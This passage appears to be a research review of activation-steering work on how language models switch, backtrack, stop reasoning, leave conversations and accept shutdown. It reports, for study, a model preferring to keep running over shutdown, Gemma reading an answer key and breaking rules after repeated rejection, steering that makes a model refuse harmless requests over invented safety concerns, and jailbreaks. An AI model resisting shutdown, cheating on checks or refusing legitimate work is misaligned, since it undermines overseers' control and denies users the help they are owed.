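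A classifier could, however, get such a score by detecting the model's next-word probabilities as they form. Leckie and colleagues did not test whether their direction predicts switches better than those probabilities do. Lacosse and colleagues compared activations with probabilities in a different setting, in which Llama 3.3 70B was given lists written by people. A probe on the activations had an AUROC of 0.57, compared with 0.75 for the probabilities of the words people wrote. The probabilities had an advantage because they depended on which word came next. The probe may also have scored low because the model was not making the switches itself.

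The choice of examples made an even larger difference. When Lacosse and colleagues replaced the next animal with one as similar or as dissimilar as possible to the previous one, the probe's AUROC rose to at least 0.96. Because these pairs exaggerate the contrast, the score is little evidence of how well the probe works on ordinary switches.

In all five of the smaller models, activity along the switching direction rose as a cluster neared its end, much as some neurons in animals become more active before the animal leaves a patch. The classifier learned to separate the last step from the earlier ones, which partly explains a high value there. The gradual rise over the earlier steps is more informative. It could reflect a growing tendency to leave. But in the association example, the chance of a switch also grows as sea animals run out, and activity along a direction that tracked that chance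 would rise in the same way.

### Steering towards and away from a switch

Leckie and colleagues then steered the models towards and away from switching along this direction. The push was half as long as the layer's average activation vector, or a tenth as long for Qwen2.5-7B. As a control, they used a push of the same length in a random direction at right angles to the switching direction. The table gives the share of steps that were switches, with a separate random control for each sign of the push.

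| Model and layer | No steering | Towards switching | Random control | Away from switching | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 24 | 0.29 | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 26 | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.32 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 14 | 0.35 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 10 | 0.32 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
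| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 30 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.36 |

The result is clearest at layer 26 of Gemma-2-9B, where the switch rate moved far in both directions while the random pushes hardly changed it. The drop to 0.07 is especially useful evidence because a disturbed model is more likely to jump between unrelated animals than to keep to one kind.

In Llama-3.1-8B, much of the effect comes from simply disturbing the model. At layer 10, the random push alone raised the switch rate from 0.32 to 0.61, and the switching direction added only 0.15 more. Pushing away from switching did not bring the rate below 0.28 at any layer.

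Even in Gemma-2-9B, the effect depends on the layer. Subtracting the direction at layers 14 to 22 made the model switch more often, up to 0.62 at layer 20, compared with 0.46 for the random control. The random controls also vary widely, giving 0.23 in one condition and 0.64 in the other at layer 14 of Gemma-2-2B. The team's significance tests pool all the steps in each condition, so they do not show how far the result falls outside the range that many random directions would produce.

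The steered lists also repeat animals. In a sample from Gemma-2-9B steered away from switching, the first 21 names include only ten different animals, and the model keeps repeating cows, pigs and goats. Repeating a farm animal breaks the instruction to name different animals, but it counts as staying in the category and so lowers the switch rate. The sample steered towards switching repeats "sloth" within 15 names. Leckie and colleagues report switch rates for the steered lists but not the number of different animals, which is the measure of success in this task.

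The direction might therefore control how closely each animal has to resemble the last, without representing whether a switch is worthwhile. Changing the sampling temperature, which sets how random a model's choices are, would have a similar effect. In the association example, doubling the temperature replaces every weight with its square root and raises the chance of a switch from 33% to 69%. Halving the temperature squares the weights and lowers the chance to 2%. To test this explanation, one could steer a model along the same direction while it writes ordinary prose and check whether its word choices also become more or less predictable.

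### The comparison that is still missing

The lens supply roughly measures what the current patch yields, which is only one of the two quantities that the marginal value theorem compares. Neither Leckie and colleagues nor Lacosse and colleagues varied how difficult it was to switch or how rich the other categories were, so their results show depletion and switching but don't show that the models make this comparison.

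In the task as it stands, the theorem hardly constrains a model's behaviour, so the timing of the model's switches can neither confirm nor refute it. People need about six seconds to switch categories, but a model writes an animal from a new category in about as many tokens as one from the old category. Its travel time is therefore close to zero, and its yield per token stays level until the category runs out. The two sides of the theorem's equation are equal throughout, which makes leaving early as good as leaving late.

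An experimenter could make switching take longer by requiring a model to write a long sentence before each new category. A model that takes this delay into account should stay longer in each category. The experimenter could also make the alternatives poorer by starting the model from a list that has already used up most other categories. The model should again stay longer. If the switching direction tracks the relative value of leaving, activity along it should be lower in both cases than in an ordinary list with the same number of unsaid animals left in the current category.

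Even then, it would be a signal for switching categories rather than stopping, since a model that moves from farm animals to sea animals is still writing its list. Leckie and colleagues did not examine how the lists ended, but research on people suggests checking whether they end after many repeats. Hills and colleagues describe experiments by Harbison and others (2009) in which people chose when to stop searching their memory and were more likely to stop once they were mainly recalling items they had already retrieved. In the sample from Gemma-2-9B steered away from switching, more than half of the first 21 names were repeats, but the list continued.

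## Steering a reasoning model to backtrack or to finish

A model solving a problem can switch approaches, as it switches categories when listing animals, or stop and answer. Two directions that researchers described in 2026 seem to affect these decisions separately. The value axis changes how readily Qwen3-8B expresses doubt and revises its work, while the halt vector changes how long DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B reasons before it answers.

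### Finding the value axis with a guessing game

Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, define value as the likelihood that a model's current strategy will achieve its goal. To find a direction for it, they used a guessing game to produce texts in which success occurs at a known moment. The player receives a paragraph and must rewrite it to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a semicolon. The only feedback is +1 or −1. After a success or five failures, the player gets a new paragraph with the same rule.

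Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 300 of these games, using 50 rules, and Qwen3-8B only read them. In each game the player guesses wrongly at first, discovers the rule between the second and sixth paragraphs, and then satisfies it on the first try every time.

Jiang and colleagues took the first paragraph after the discovery and split it at the word or mark that satisfied the rule. If the rule was to include a semicolon and the paragraph read "The bus was late; we walked home", they would subtract the average activation over "The bus was late" from the average over "we walked home". The value axis is the mean of these differences over all the games. To score a new passage, they computed the cosine between each token's activation and the axis, then averaged these cosines over the passage to get a score between −1 and 1.

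The axis distinguished tokens after the split from those before it with an AUROC above 0.95 at layers 21 and 22, when tested on 25 rules not used to build it. Most of the experiments used layer 21. Directions built the same way from layers before the 13th were nearly at right angles to the later ones, so whatever the axis represents seems to form midway through the network.

The high AUROC is weaker evidence than it looks that the axis tracks expected success. Tokens after the semicolon always come later in the paragraph, so the axis may partly encode position. Because the player has also stated the correct rule before starting the paragraph, a reader should expect success from the first word. The main change at the semicolon is that the player has met the requirement, so the axis might represent having done what was asked at least as much as expecting to succeed. Evidence for expected success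 has to come from other tasks.

### The value axis in mathematics and code

Jiang and colleagues had Qwen3-8B attempt 455 questions from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, and asked it whether each answer was correct. The average score on the axis over the last ten tokens before the reply separated the questions on which the model was mostly confident from the rest, with an AUROC above 0.75. The score was higher on "yes" than on "no", but this reversed when they asked whether the answer was incorrect, so the axis was not just detecting agreement.

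They also collected ten solutions to each question and searched them for phrases such as "Wait" and "Let me recheck". The 1,584 solutions with such a phrase had lower average scores than the 2,966 without one, even at the same stage of the solution. The score dropped sharply just before the model backtracked. Because the drop came so close to the phrase, it could partly reflect the model preparing to write it. Probes applied just before an end-of-text token have the same problem.

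The results on code are harder to interpret. Across 225 programming problems, the axis tended to be higher on a correct solution than on a damaged copy. Shuffling the lines made the largest difference (1.05 standard deviations), followed by giving all the variables single-letter names (0.69). Bugs and syntax errors made less difference, even though they stop a program from working and renaming variables doesn't. The axis may track how familiar or readable the code looks as well as whether it is correct.

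Steering gives better evidence that the model uses the axis. When Jiang and colleagues added the axis to the activations at layer 21, Qwen3-8B more often predicted that a partial solution would succeed, and it backtracked less. Its programs became shorter, with fewer comments and fewer type hints (labels for the kind of data a variable holds). Subtracting the axis had the opposite effects, including long, rambling comments. Jiang and colleagues did not compare these effects with those of a random push of the same size, but a general disturbance probably wouldn't make the model more confident when the axis is added and less confident when it is subtracted.

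These experiments measured whether a solution backtracked, not how long it was. The two are related in Qwen3-8B, where 74% of the solutions that backtracked ran past 2,500 tokens, compared with 33% of those that did not. Backtracking may make a solution longer, but a longer solution also has more chances to contain the word "Wait", so we can't tell from these figures whether steering along the axis would change when the model stops.

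### The current course and its alternatives

Training can shift the value axis without targeting it. Jiang and colleagues trained 50 versions of Qwen3-8B with direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely. Each version learned to pick a particular word, such as "grapefruit", from a short list. The share of trials in which that word scored highest on the axis rose from 21%, close to chance, to 36.2%. It rose in 44 of the 50 versions.

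The change affected unrelated programming tasks. When a model was asked to use its preferred word in variable names, it wrote shorter programs with fewer comments. Models trained to avoid a word wrote longer programs when they had to use it. The axis seems to reflect a general confidence that can spread from a trained habit to an unrelated task. But it reflects preferences only loosely, since the trained models picked their word 88% of the time.

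The axis also responded only to the model's own words. In ten of the trained models, the share of trials in which the preferred word ranked highest rose from 24.1% to 35.9% when the word was in the model's reply, but only from 19.3% to 20.2% when it was in the user's list of options. Adding the axis to a word in that list did not make the original model choose that word more often.

A second direction, which Jiang and colleagues call the boundary axis, did affect the choice. They built it by comparing the paragraph written after the first +1 with the paragraph that received the +1. When they added it to an option, the model chose that option 44.1% of the time, up from 37.7%. The value axis therefore seems to measure how the current course is going, while the choice between courses depends on something else, and the net value of continuing depends on both.

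Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly tested cases where they had strong expectations about the result, and that the guessing game may have left "spurious components" in the axis. Scores on ordinary chatbot requests support this caution. They were high when a user asked the model to extract facts from a passage, and low for short political questions such as whether Taiwan is part of China. The model did not show this pattern before it was trained to be an assistant. The score can therefore depend on both the chance of success and which requests a company has trained its model to answer readily.

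### The halt vector

Jayabahu and Adeleke used the same method but compared activations before and after the answer settled. They took DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's correct solutions to mathematics problems and defined the answer as settled once the model always gave its first token a probability of at least 0.9 from then on. The halt vector is the average activation after that point minus the average before it, over 457 solutions to 83 problems. Both averages come from the same solution, so the problem and its difficulty cannot account for the difference.

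They first tried the more obvious contrast, between correct and incorrect solutions, but rejected it because it scored an AUROC of 0.955 at layer 0. The network had not computed anything by then, so the score must have come from the wording of the problems. The halt vector scores 0.573 at layer 0 and rises to 0.758 at layer 18. Its score measures how well it separates positions after the answer settles from earlier ones, not how well it predicts when the unmodified model will stop, which usually happens long after the answer has settled.

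To steer the model, they changed each activation h at the chosen layer to

h + (α/100) · ‖h̄‖ · û

where û is the halt vector scaled to a length of 1, ‖h̄‖ is the average length of the activations and α is the strength. With α = 10, the push is a tenth as long as a typical activation. A negative α pushes the other way. The table gives results for 64 problems.

| Layer | Strength | Median thinking tokens | Runs that finished thinking | Accuracy |
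|---|---|---|---|---|
| no steering | 0 | 4,746 | 80% | 72% |
| 6 | +10 | 981 | 77% | 14% |
| 12 | +10 | 3,685 | 75% | 28% |
| 18 | +10 | 3,256 | 83% | 56% |
| 18 | +25 | 18 | 89% | 12% |
| 24 | +10 | 4,619 | 78% | 72% |
| 24 | +25 | 3,180 | 80% | 61% |

Steering controlled the length of the model's thinking most closely at layer 18, where steering strength and length had a correlation of −0.82. A strength of +10 shortened thinking by 31%, but accuracy fell from 72% to about 56%, so steering made the model finish whether or not it had solved the problem. At +25, the model wrote only 18 tokens before answering.

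Layer 24 needed stronger steering and had a much weaker correlation, −0.24. But a strength of +25 there shortened thinking by 33% and left accuracy at 61%. The advantage over layer 18 was about three of the 64 problems, too few to show that layer 24 is better. The result does show that the layer with the strongest correlation isn't necessarily the one that best preserves accuracy.

### Training a model to stop by itself

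Jayabahu and Adeleke then tried to build the effect into the model's weights, so that the model would stop without steering. They selected 24 problems that the model could answer long before it stopped thinking. For each solution, they found the earliest point at which cutting off the thinking gave the right answer. They trained small additions to the weights of layers 0 to 18 and left the later layers unchanged so that they would still respond to the halt vector.

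The first objective was to make the activation at layer 18 extend further along the halt vector after the marked point. This had the opposite of the intended effect. The version with the largest extension spent 43% longer thinking than the original model. Its accuracy fell from 81% to 57%, and it failed to finish thinking in 39% of runs, up from 5%.

An activation has thousands of numbers, and requiring it to extend further along a vector specifies only one. Suppose it had just two, the first giving its position along the halt vector and the second holding the equation the model is working on. Steering might change (1, 5) to (3, 5), which keeps the equation. An objective that depends only on the first number would score (3, −2) just as highly, although the equation has been lost.

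The objective that worked specified the entire activation. At each token, the target was the original model's activation plus the steering push, which reached full strength at the marked point. In the example, only (3, 5) would meet this target. At a steering strength of 25, the trained model used 25% fewer thinking tokens on the 24 problems, and its accuracy was 79.2%, compared with 81.2% for the original.

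Measurements of the activations fit this explanation. For each unit of movement along the halt vector, activations moved at most 3.66 units in other directions in the versions trained on the entire activation, and at least 5.22 in those trained on the projection alone. More sideways movement was associated with lower accuracy. This doesn't prove the explanation, because the sideways movement stayed within the range that occurs in the original model. Jayabahu and Adeleke also added a penalty on sideways movement to the first objective, but it suppressed nearly all movement along the halt vector too, so the test was uninformative.

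The trained model also shortened its thinking by 20% to 24% on five sets of unseen problems, with accuracy within three points of the original model's. The share of runs that hit the 16,000-token limit without finishing fell from 31% to 6% on one AIME exam and from 38% to 9% on another. But twelve passes through 150 problems instead of 24 almost erased the effect, apparently because the training also rewarded the model for reproducing its original, longer solutions.

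With a push of strength 10, training shortened thinking by 11% on the 24 problems but left it about the same on problems with no early right answer. The model therefore learned something about when to stop, since a model that had only learned to stop earlier would have shortened its thinking on both kinds. At strength 25, training also shortened thinking on the second kind by 13%, without lowering accuracy. The timing in the training data came from the answer key, and the halt vector only made the model stop.

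### Comparing the two directions at the same layer

Jayabahu and Adeleke also built a version of the value axis in their own model, from a similar guessing game. They emphasise in their abstract and introduction that steering along it does not change how long the model thinks. They compare a correlation of −0.82 for the halt vector with +0.09 for the value axis, but the first comes from layer 18 and the second from layer 6. At layer 6, the halt vector's correlation was −0.60.

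The difference at layer 6 is still large. Subtracting the halt vector at a strength of 50 kept the model thinking up to the 12,288-token limit in every run, while steering equally strongly along the value axis did not change length. But layer 6 may be too early for a fair test of the value axis, because it is only about a fifth of the way through this 28-layer model. In Qwen3-8B, the axis forms after layer 13 of 36, more than a third of the way through.

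For comparison, Jayabahu and Adeleke repeated the successful training procedure at layer 18 with the same strength but different directions. They measured thinking on the 24 training problems and on AMC, a set of unseen competition problems.

| Direction | Change in thinking, training problems | Change in thinking, AMC |
|---|---|---|
| Halt vector | −25% | −24% |
| Value axis | −4% | −2% |
| Random direction | +10% | +3% |

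Repeating the halt-vector training with other random seeds changed its result by only about two percentage points, so chance variation in training is unlikely to explain the gap. The comparison used only one random direction, but its result and the value-axis result together show that training on an arbitrary target at layer 18 does not by itself teach the model to stop.

### Expecting success and being finished

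One interpretation is that the value axis tracks the prospects of the current approach and the halt vector tracks whether the work is finished. In the invented states, neither quantity alone is enough to determine when to stop, since B's prospects fall between those of A and C, and only A is nearly finished. But a model with both could stop when the work was finished or when the prospects were too poor to justify another step.

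This interpretation also explains why a low score on the value axis leads the model to backtrack instead of answering. If the current approach is unlikely to work, that is a reason to try another one, but not always a reason to stop.

The halt vector and the replicated value axis have a cosine close to zero. This is only weak evidence that they represent different things, because activations in this model have 3,584 coordinates, and two random directions in that space typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. Readings along perpendicular directions can also be correlated, since prospects of success and completion may both rise as a solution comes together. The two directions' different effects on output length are more informative.

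Even that evidence is incomplete, because Jayabahu and Adeleke replicated the value axis in a different model. Its AUROC there was 0.78, well below the 0.95 in Qwen3-8B, and they did not check whether it changed the model's confidence or how often it backtracked, so it may be a poor copy that has no effect. A stronger test would steer one model along both directions and measure backtracking and solution length each time. The value axis should change backtracking more than a push in a random direction does, and the halt vector should change length even in solutions with no backtracking to remove.

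A study of the model in which the halt vector was later found makes a clean division less likely. Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recorded activations at the token that opens the thinking, before the model had written anything, in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*. They subtracted the average activations for the easiest math problems from those for harder ones. Adding the resulting direction made the model think longer, and subtracting it made the thinking shorter and less accurate. The direction works at least partly by changing the score of the end-of-thinking token.

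Difficulty is closely related to prospects, so this direction connects prospects with finishing, in a way that suits hard problems like state B but not hopeless ones like state C. Sheng and colleagues raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 50.4% to 55.0% by adding a little of the direction, so some of these problems were probably more like B.

### Finished or only late

The halt vector might instead encode how late a position is in the solution. An answer always settles partway through, so the positions after that point are later than those before it. Jayabahu and Adeleke acknowledge this, and suggest that pushing the model towards late positions makes it commit to an answer and stop, as it normally does at the end. They also found that activity along the vector keeps rising well after the model could have answered correctly. This rise is what we would expect if the vector encodes position, whereas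 a signal that the work is finished should level off, unless it also reflects growing certainty.

Directions built from position alone can shorten reasoning. Eisenstadt, Zimerman and Wolf (2025), in *Overclocking LLM Reasoning*, labelled every token of a model's thinking with its relative position, from just above 0 at the start to 1 at the end, and fitted a linear regression to predict this number from the last layer's activations. Adding the fitted direction to the activations as the model worked shortened its thinking. In one example, the model was still repeating itself after 2,048 tokens without the added direction, but with it the model finished in 806 tokens and got the right answer.

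Predicting a token's relative position in a solution requires some estimate of how much work remains, because the 500th token is halfway through a 1,000-token solution but a tenth of the way through a 5,000-token one. A direction for relative position could therefore be useful for stopping, though it doesn't indicate whether the remaining work is worthwhile. Rufail, Huang and colleagues, in *The Progress Helix Tracks Reasoning Depth in Language Models*, found signs that Llama, Gemma and Qwen models track relative position, with activations that trace one full turn of a curve over a solution.

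In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) obtained similar control without using information about when the answer settled. They prompted Llama 3.1 8B to number its steps and mark its final answer, and subtracted the average activation just before a step from the average just before the answer mark. Adding the resulting direction shortened the reasoning, and subtracting it prolonged it. Accuracy changed by only about one percentage point at low strengths, but at high strengths the model fell into loops. The direction also captures being about to answer, so it doesn't isolate how far along the reasoning is either.

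Their probes suggest that signals of how far a model has got in a solution generalize across tasks better than signals of whether it will succeed. A probe for step number, trained on grade-school mathematics, was right at least 85% of the time on harder mathematics and on general knowledge questions. A predictor of whether the answer would be correct had an AUROC of 0.87 on grade-school problems, but only 0.73 on the harder mathematics and 0.64 on the general questions. A direction like the halt vector might therefore work on many tasks, including some where an operator can't reliably judge whether to use it.

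Sun and colleagues tried combining the two by prolonging the reasoning only when their predictor expected a wrong answer, which was about 12% of the time. Accuracy rose by 0.76 percentage points, compared with 0.38 to 0.45 when they prolonged every solution. The gain is small partly because predicting an error doesn't show whether more reasoning would fix it, which is the difference between states B and C.

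An experimenter could test whether the halt vector represents being finished or being late in an attempt by putting a complete worked solution in the prompt, so that the model has nothing left to do when it starts thinking. Activity along the vector should be high at once if it represents being finished, and low if it represents lateness. A problem the model cannot solve would test the opposite case, because the model would be late in a long attempt but still unfinished. Jayabahu and Adeleke built the vector only from correct solutions, not from such attempts.

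### Features that lengthen reasoning

Researchers have also used sparse autoencoders to look for directions that affect the length of reasoning. In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) trained one with 65,536 features on layer 19 of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They looked for features active near ten words that reasoning models often use when hesitating or reconsidering. After reading examples, they kept 46 that seemed to represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

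They then amplified individual features while the model solved problems. They report detailed results for seven features, five of which lengthened the reasoning on all three sets of questions. The largest increase in length on MATH-500 was 20.5%, with accuracy rising from 93.2% to 94.0%. Another feature shortened the reasoning by 10% to 15%. The feature that improved accuracy most, which they associate with uncertainty, also shortened the reasoning slightly.

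That feature raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 53.3% to 66.7%, a gain of only four questions on a 30-question exam. Galichin and colleagues also chose most of the tested features because those features had improved accuracy on MATH-500, so the later gains on that set are partly a result of selection. The changes in length are more convincing, although the team did not compare them with the changes from amplifying unrelated features.

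Amplifying a feature could lengthen reasoning just by making the model write "Wait" more often, since each "Wait" tends to begin another check. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested whether such words alone can activate features that appear to represent reasoning. For each combination of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features that best distinguished reasoning from ordinary text. For each feature, they then inserted a few of the words that most activated it into ordinary text. Between 45% and 90% of the features became more active, depending on the combination. With the autoencoder that Galichin and colleagues had trained, the figures were 77% and 59% on two datasets.

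Gemini 3 Pro looked for counterexamples to 248 of the features that did not respond to inserted words. It wrote text that contained no reasoning but still activated a feature, and reworded reasoning so that the feature no longer activated. None of the 248 passed as a genuine reasoning feature. This is a strict standard, and Ma and colleagues chose their features by a different method, so the result doesn't show that all 46 of the earlier features are word detectors. Steering also worked less well in this later study. Of three features amplified in Gemma-3-12B, one left accuracy on AIME unchanged and two lowered it, and all three lowered accuracy on GPQA.

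Ma and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders favour such words because training penalizes each active feature. Representing a weak component adds more to the penalty than it removes from the reconstruction error. Suppose reasoning adds a component of 1 for a recurring word such as "Wait", and a component of 0.1 in each of 100 directions that vary with the content. The two contributions have the same Euclidean norm. But if the penalty subtracts 0.2 from every component and removes any that would fall below zero, the word keeps 0.8 and the content disappears.

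Jiang and colleagues identified backtracking by searching for words such as "Wait". If the value axis simply detects such words, that could also explain part of its effect on backtracking. It would not easily explain why steering also changed the model's stated chance of success and the number of comments in its code. A direct test would be to insert "Wait" into unrelated text and check whether activation along the axis falls.

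## Steering the choice to leave a conversation or accept shutdown

Steering along the halt vector shortens a model's thinking, but the model still answers and the conversation can continue. Other experiments let the model choose whether to continue the conversation. Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025), in *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, gave models three ways to leave: calling a tool, writing a set phrase, or answering a message that asked whether they wanted to leave. When three open models continued real chatbot conversations, they left 0.28% to 32% of them, depending on the model and the method of leaving.

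These figures are probably too high. Ensign and colleagues put false positives for the third method at 22%. Models also left up to four times as often when another model had written the earlier replies. Allowing for both, Ensign and colleagues estimate a range of 0.06% to 7%.

Leaving differs from refusing a request. In up to 13% of the real conversations, the model left without refusing anything. Jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training, made two Qwen models refuse less but leave more.

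The rates of leaving without refusing are less certain. A model that leaves by calling the tool may write no reply, so Ensign and colleagues could not observe both choices in one run. They measured leaving and refusing in separate runs, then multiplied the rate of leaving by the rate of not refusing. If a model refused in half of its runs and left in exactly those runs, this method would give 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%, although the true rate would be zero. The opposite effects of jailbreaks on refusing and leaving don't depend on this calculation, so they are better evidence that the two differ.

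### A feature that makes Gemma leave

Ensign and colleagues also wrote BailBench, a set of 1,630 prompts that might lead a model to leave, 1,460 of which concern harm. A small follow-up study used these prompts to look inside Gemma-3-12B for the cause of leaving. After the model replied to a harmful request, it received a "well-being check" on whether it wanted to continue. It could choose to leave if it felt upset or disrespected, or if it preferred a new conversation.

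The researcher built two difference-of-means directions from about 16,000 runs, one for leaving, using only runs in which the model had complied with the request, and one for refusing, using only runs in which it chose to continue. Each direction still affected both behaviours. A sparse autoencoder feature at layer 31 strongly changed the rate of leaving but barely changed the rate of refusal. After the researcher subtracted this feature's component from the refusal direction, steering along the remainder changed refusal but hardly changed leaving.

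The refusal direction's lack of effect on the choice to leave is evidence that refusing and leaving are separate, because the direction acted during the first reply and could have affected that later choice. The leaving feature's lack of effect on refusal is uninformative, because the researcher added the feature when the model had already refused or complied and was answering the check.

The texts that most activated the feature were definitions, policies and other formal explanations, with no sign of distress. The researcher therefore tested whether explaining makes the model leave. The model left more than twice as often when the check required an explanation as when it made one optional, and half as often when the check forbade one. Having to give reasons may make it harder to justify continuing a harmful conversation. But steering with the feature did not make the model attend more to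 the harmful request, so the mechanism remains unclear.

The researcher cautions that these results cover one model and only one of the three ways of leaving, and Ensign and colleagues found that the way of leaving strongly affects which prompts a model leaves. The check also included a statement that Gemma's answer would not affect the conversation, and it offered a new conversation in place of the current one, which is closer to switching than to stopping. The feature may have more control over how Gemma answers a question about its well-being than over whether it stops.

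Ren and colleagues (2026), in *AI Wellbeing*, gave models a tool for ending the conversation and found that the models tended to use it in conversations they rated as making them less happy. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, a critical review of research on pleasure and displeasure in language models, notes that this relationship was much stronger in some models than in others. Williams also suggests an alternative explanation, that a model may learn which topics are inappropriate, and this could make it both end such conversations and report disliking them.

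### Rewards and punishments in a maze

A model might also leave because its work is going badly. Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, looked for a general representation of how things are going. They trained models to move through a maze of emoji chosen to have no good or bad associations. One emoji gave a reward, another gave a penalty, and a third gave a very small penalty per step.

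The punishment vector is the average activation on routes ending at the penalized emoji minus the average on other routes. Han and colleagues built the reward vector the same way, and the two point in nearly opposite directions. They call the line between them a functional welfare axis, meaning it estimates how well the model is doing relative to its goals. They don't claim that the model feels anything.

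In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) report that adding the punishment vector made models describe themselves more negatively, fall into loops of self-doubt when doing mathematics, rate their answers as less likely to be right, and refuse more harmless requests. The reward vector had the opposite effects. Both vectors also worked in models that had never trained on the maze, so the maze training seems to have drawn on a direction that already existed.

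It is less clear whether this direction represents prospects. Activity along it was higher after correct answers than after wrong ones, but Williams points out that in the mathematics test, Han and colleagues measured it just after telling the model "That's right" or "That's wrong". The activity could therefore reflect the feedback instead of the model's own estimate. In the maze, the models could see the neighbouring tiles before they moved. The direction may represent an outcome that has just arrived or is about to, rather than the prospects of a longer piece of work. The two can differ, as in the invented state B, where the current answer is poor but the prospects are good.

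Some of the steering effects could come from changes in word choice. The punishment vector makes words for failure and impossibility more likely, and all four measures are sensitive to such words. Negative self-descriptions and self-doubt contain them, refusals often begin with "I can't", and the confidence measure compares the probabilities of "True" and "False". Jiang and colleagues checked for a similar problem with the value axis by also asking whether an answer was incorrect. Asking that question while steering with the punishment vector would show whether the vector lowers confidence or only makes the word "False" more likely.

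The axis overlaps little with the main direction separating pleasant from unpleasant emotions. The cosine between them was 0.12, so about 1.4% of the axis's squared length lies along that direction.

The punishment vector makes a model spend longer on a mathematics problem, rechecking it repeatedly, but decline other requests at once, so the axis does not simply measure willingness to continue either. Williams thinks the axis may represent the value of persisting compared with switching, but the evidence is too weak to establish this. The maze could not test the idea because the models could not quit, and each tile they visited became penalized, which ruled out going back.

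Even without steering, a model that registers failure may look for a forbidden way to succeed instead of stopping. When Jhaveri and colleagues repeatedly rejected Gemma 3 27B's answers, it expressed more frustration and broke more rules. Its rate of reading the answer key rose by 38 percentage points.

### Choosing between tasks

The net value of continuing depends on a comparison between options, and research on task preferences measures such comparisons directly. In *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an early report on this research, Gemma-3-27B repeatedly saw two tasks and chose one to complete. Each task received a score μ, fitted so that

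P(A chosen over B) = Φ(μ_A − μ_B),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Equal scores give a 50% chance of choosing A, and a lead of 1 gives 84%.

A linear probe on the model's activations predicted these scores with a correlation of 0.86, or 0.82 for topics absent from its training data. Prompting the model with the claim that it hated cheese shifted its choices and the probe's output together. Steering had a weaker effect. Adding the probe's direction to one task and subtracting it from the other changed the probability of choosing a task by only about 17%, even though the test used pairs on which the model was undecided.

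*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) later reported almost complete control of the same model's choices. Across 150 pairs of tasks, the model chose the steered task about 1% of the time with a strong negative push and 99% of the time with a strong positive one. Random directions had no effect. The choice of layer probably explains much of why steering was weaker in the early report. That report took its direction from layer 31, whereas Gilg and colleagues steered at layer 23. They found that steering worked best between layers 17 and 26, although the probe generalized best at layer 32.

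The result did not carry over to Qwen-3.5-122B, where the probe predicted preferences even better but steering had no comparable effect. Even in Gemma, where steering along the direction can determine a choice, the model doesn't need the direction to choose. Williams notes that removing it barely changed the model's ordinary choices.

Stopping was not an option in these experiments, and refusals are a poor substitute because steering in either direction can cause them. Strong negative steering made Gemma refuse harmless requests over invented safety concerns. Strong positive steering raised its compliance with harmful requests from none to 65%, but also made it refuse some ordinary work as beneath it. The probe also scored true statements higher than false ones, so it does not isolate preference from correctness.

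### Accepting shutdown

In a shutdown, the operator, not the model, decides to stop. In *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, Davaripour (2026) tested whether steering could make a very small model accept that decision. The model read a short scenario and chose between two lettered answers, one that accepted the shutdown (STOP) and one that left the process running (KEEP).

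Davaripour found the direction in which a small change at layer 10 most increases the model's preference for KEEP, and averaged it over 24 training scenarios. The software steered only if a separate classifier identified the scenario as a shutdown and the model preferred KEEP. It then pushed the activation in the opposite direction, trying five strengths in order, from 1% to 20% of the activation's length. It accepted the first that changed the answer to STOP without moving much probability away from the two valid answers.

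The main test had 96 shutdown scenarios, each asked twice with the answer options in opposite orders. The classifier recognised 72 of the scenarios, or 144 questions, and the model preferred KEEP on 84 of those questions. Steering changed two of these answers. Across all 192 shutdown questions, the share of STOP answers rose from 39.6% to 40.6%.

Two more answers changed in a smaller validation set. In all four cases, the model already chose STOP when the options appeared in the other order, so steering may only have overcome a preference for a particular letter or position. The software also had up to five attempts at each question. Davaripour acknowledges that showing how much the direction contributed would require a baseline with the same number of attempts.

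Even a high success rate would reveal little about how an agent would respond to a shutdown order during a task. The model in this test indicated a preference for a letter, and no process was running. An agent may be hundreds of steps into an unfinished task when the order arrives, and to comply it would have to stop calling tools and leave the shutdown mechanism alone. Choosing STOP in a quiz does not show that it would do either.

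Accepting shutdown also requires something other than a stop signal. In state B, the net value of continuing is +0.50, so an accurate stop signal would favour continuing. An operator who orders a shutdown wants the agent to stop anyway, and may have reasons that the agent's estimate leaves out.

### Separating the reasons for stopping

In some simple situations, we would expect a model to behave differently depending on whether it wants to leave, expects to fail or is ready to stop. In this table, the net value of continuing includes only the task's benefits and drawbacks.

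| Situation | Wants to leave | Expects to fail | Net value of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive user, easy unfinished task | yes | no | positive |
| Friendly user, impossible proof | no | yes | negative |
| Friendly user, finished task | no | no | negative |

The experiments provide reasonable evidence that leaving differs from refusing, but they have not separated wanting to leave from expecting to fail. Ensign and colleagues saw a Qwen model leave after a user correctly pointed out its mistake, apparently because it had lost confidence in its ability to give accurate information. Steering along the functional welfare axis also changes confidence, mood and refusal together.

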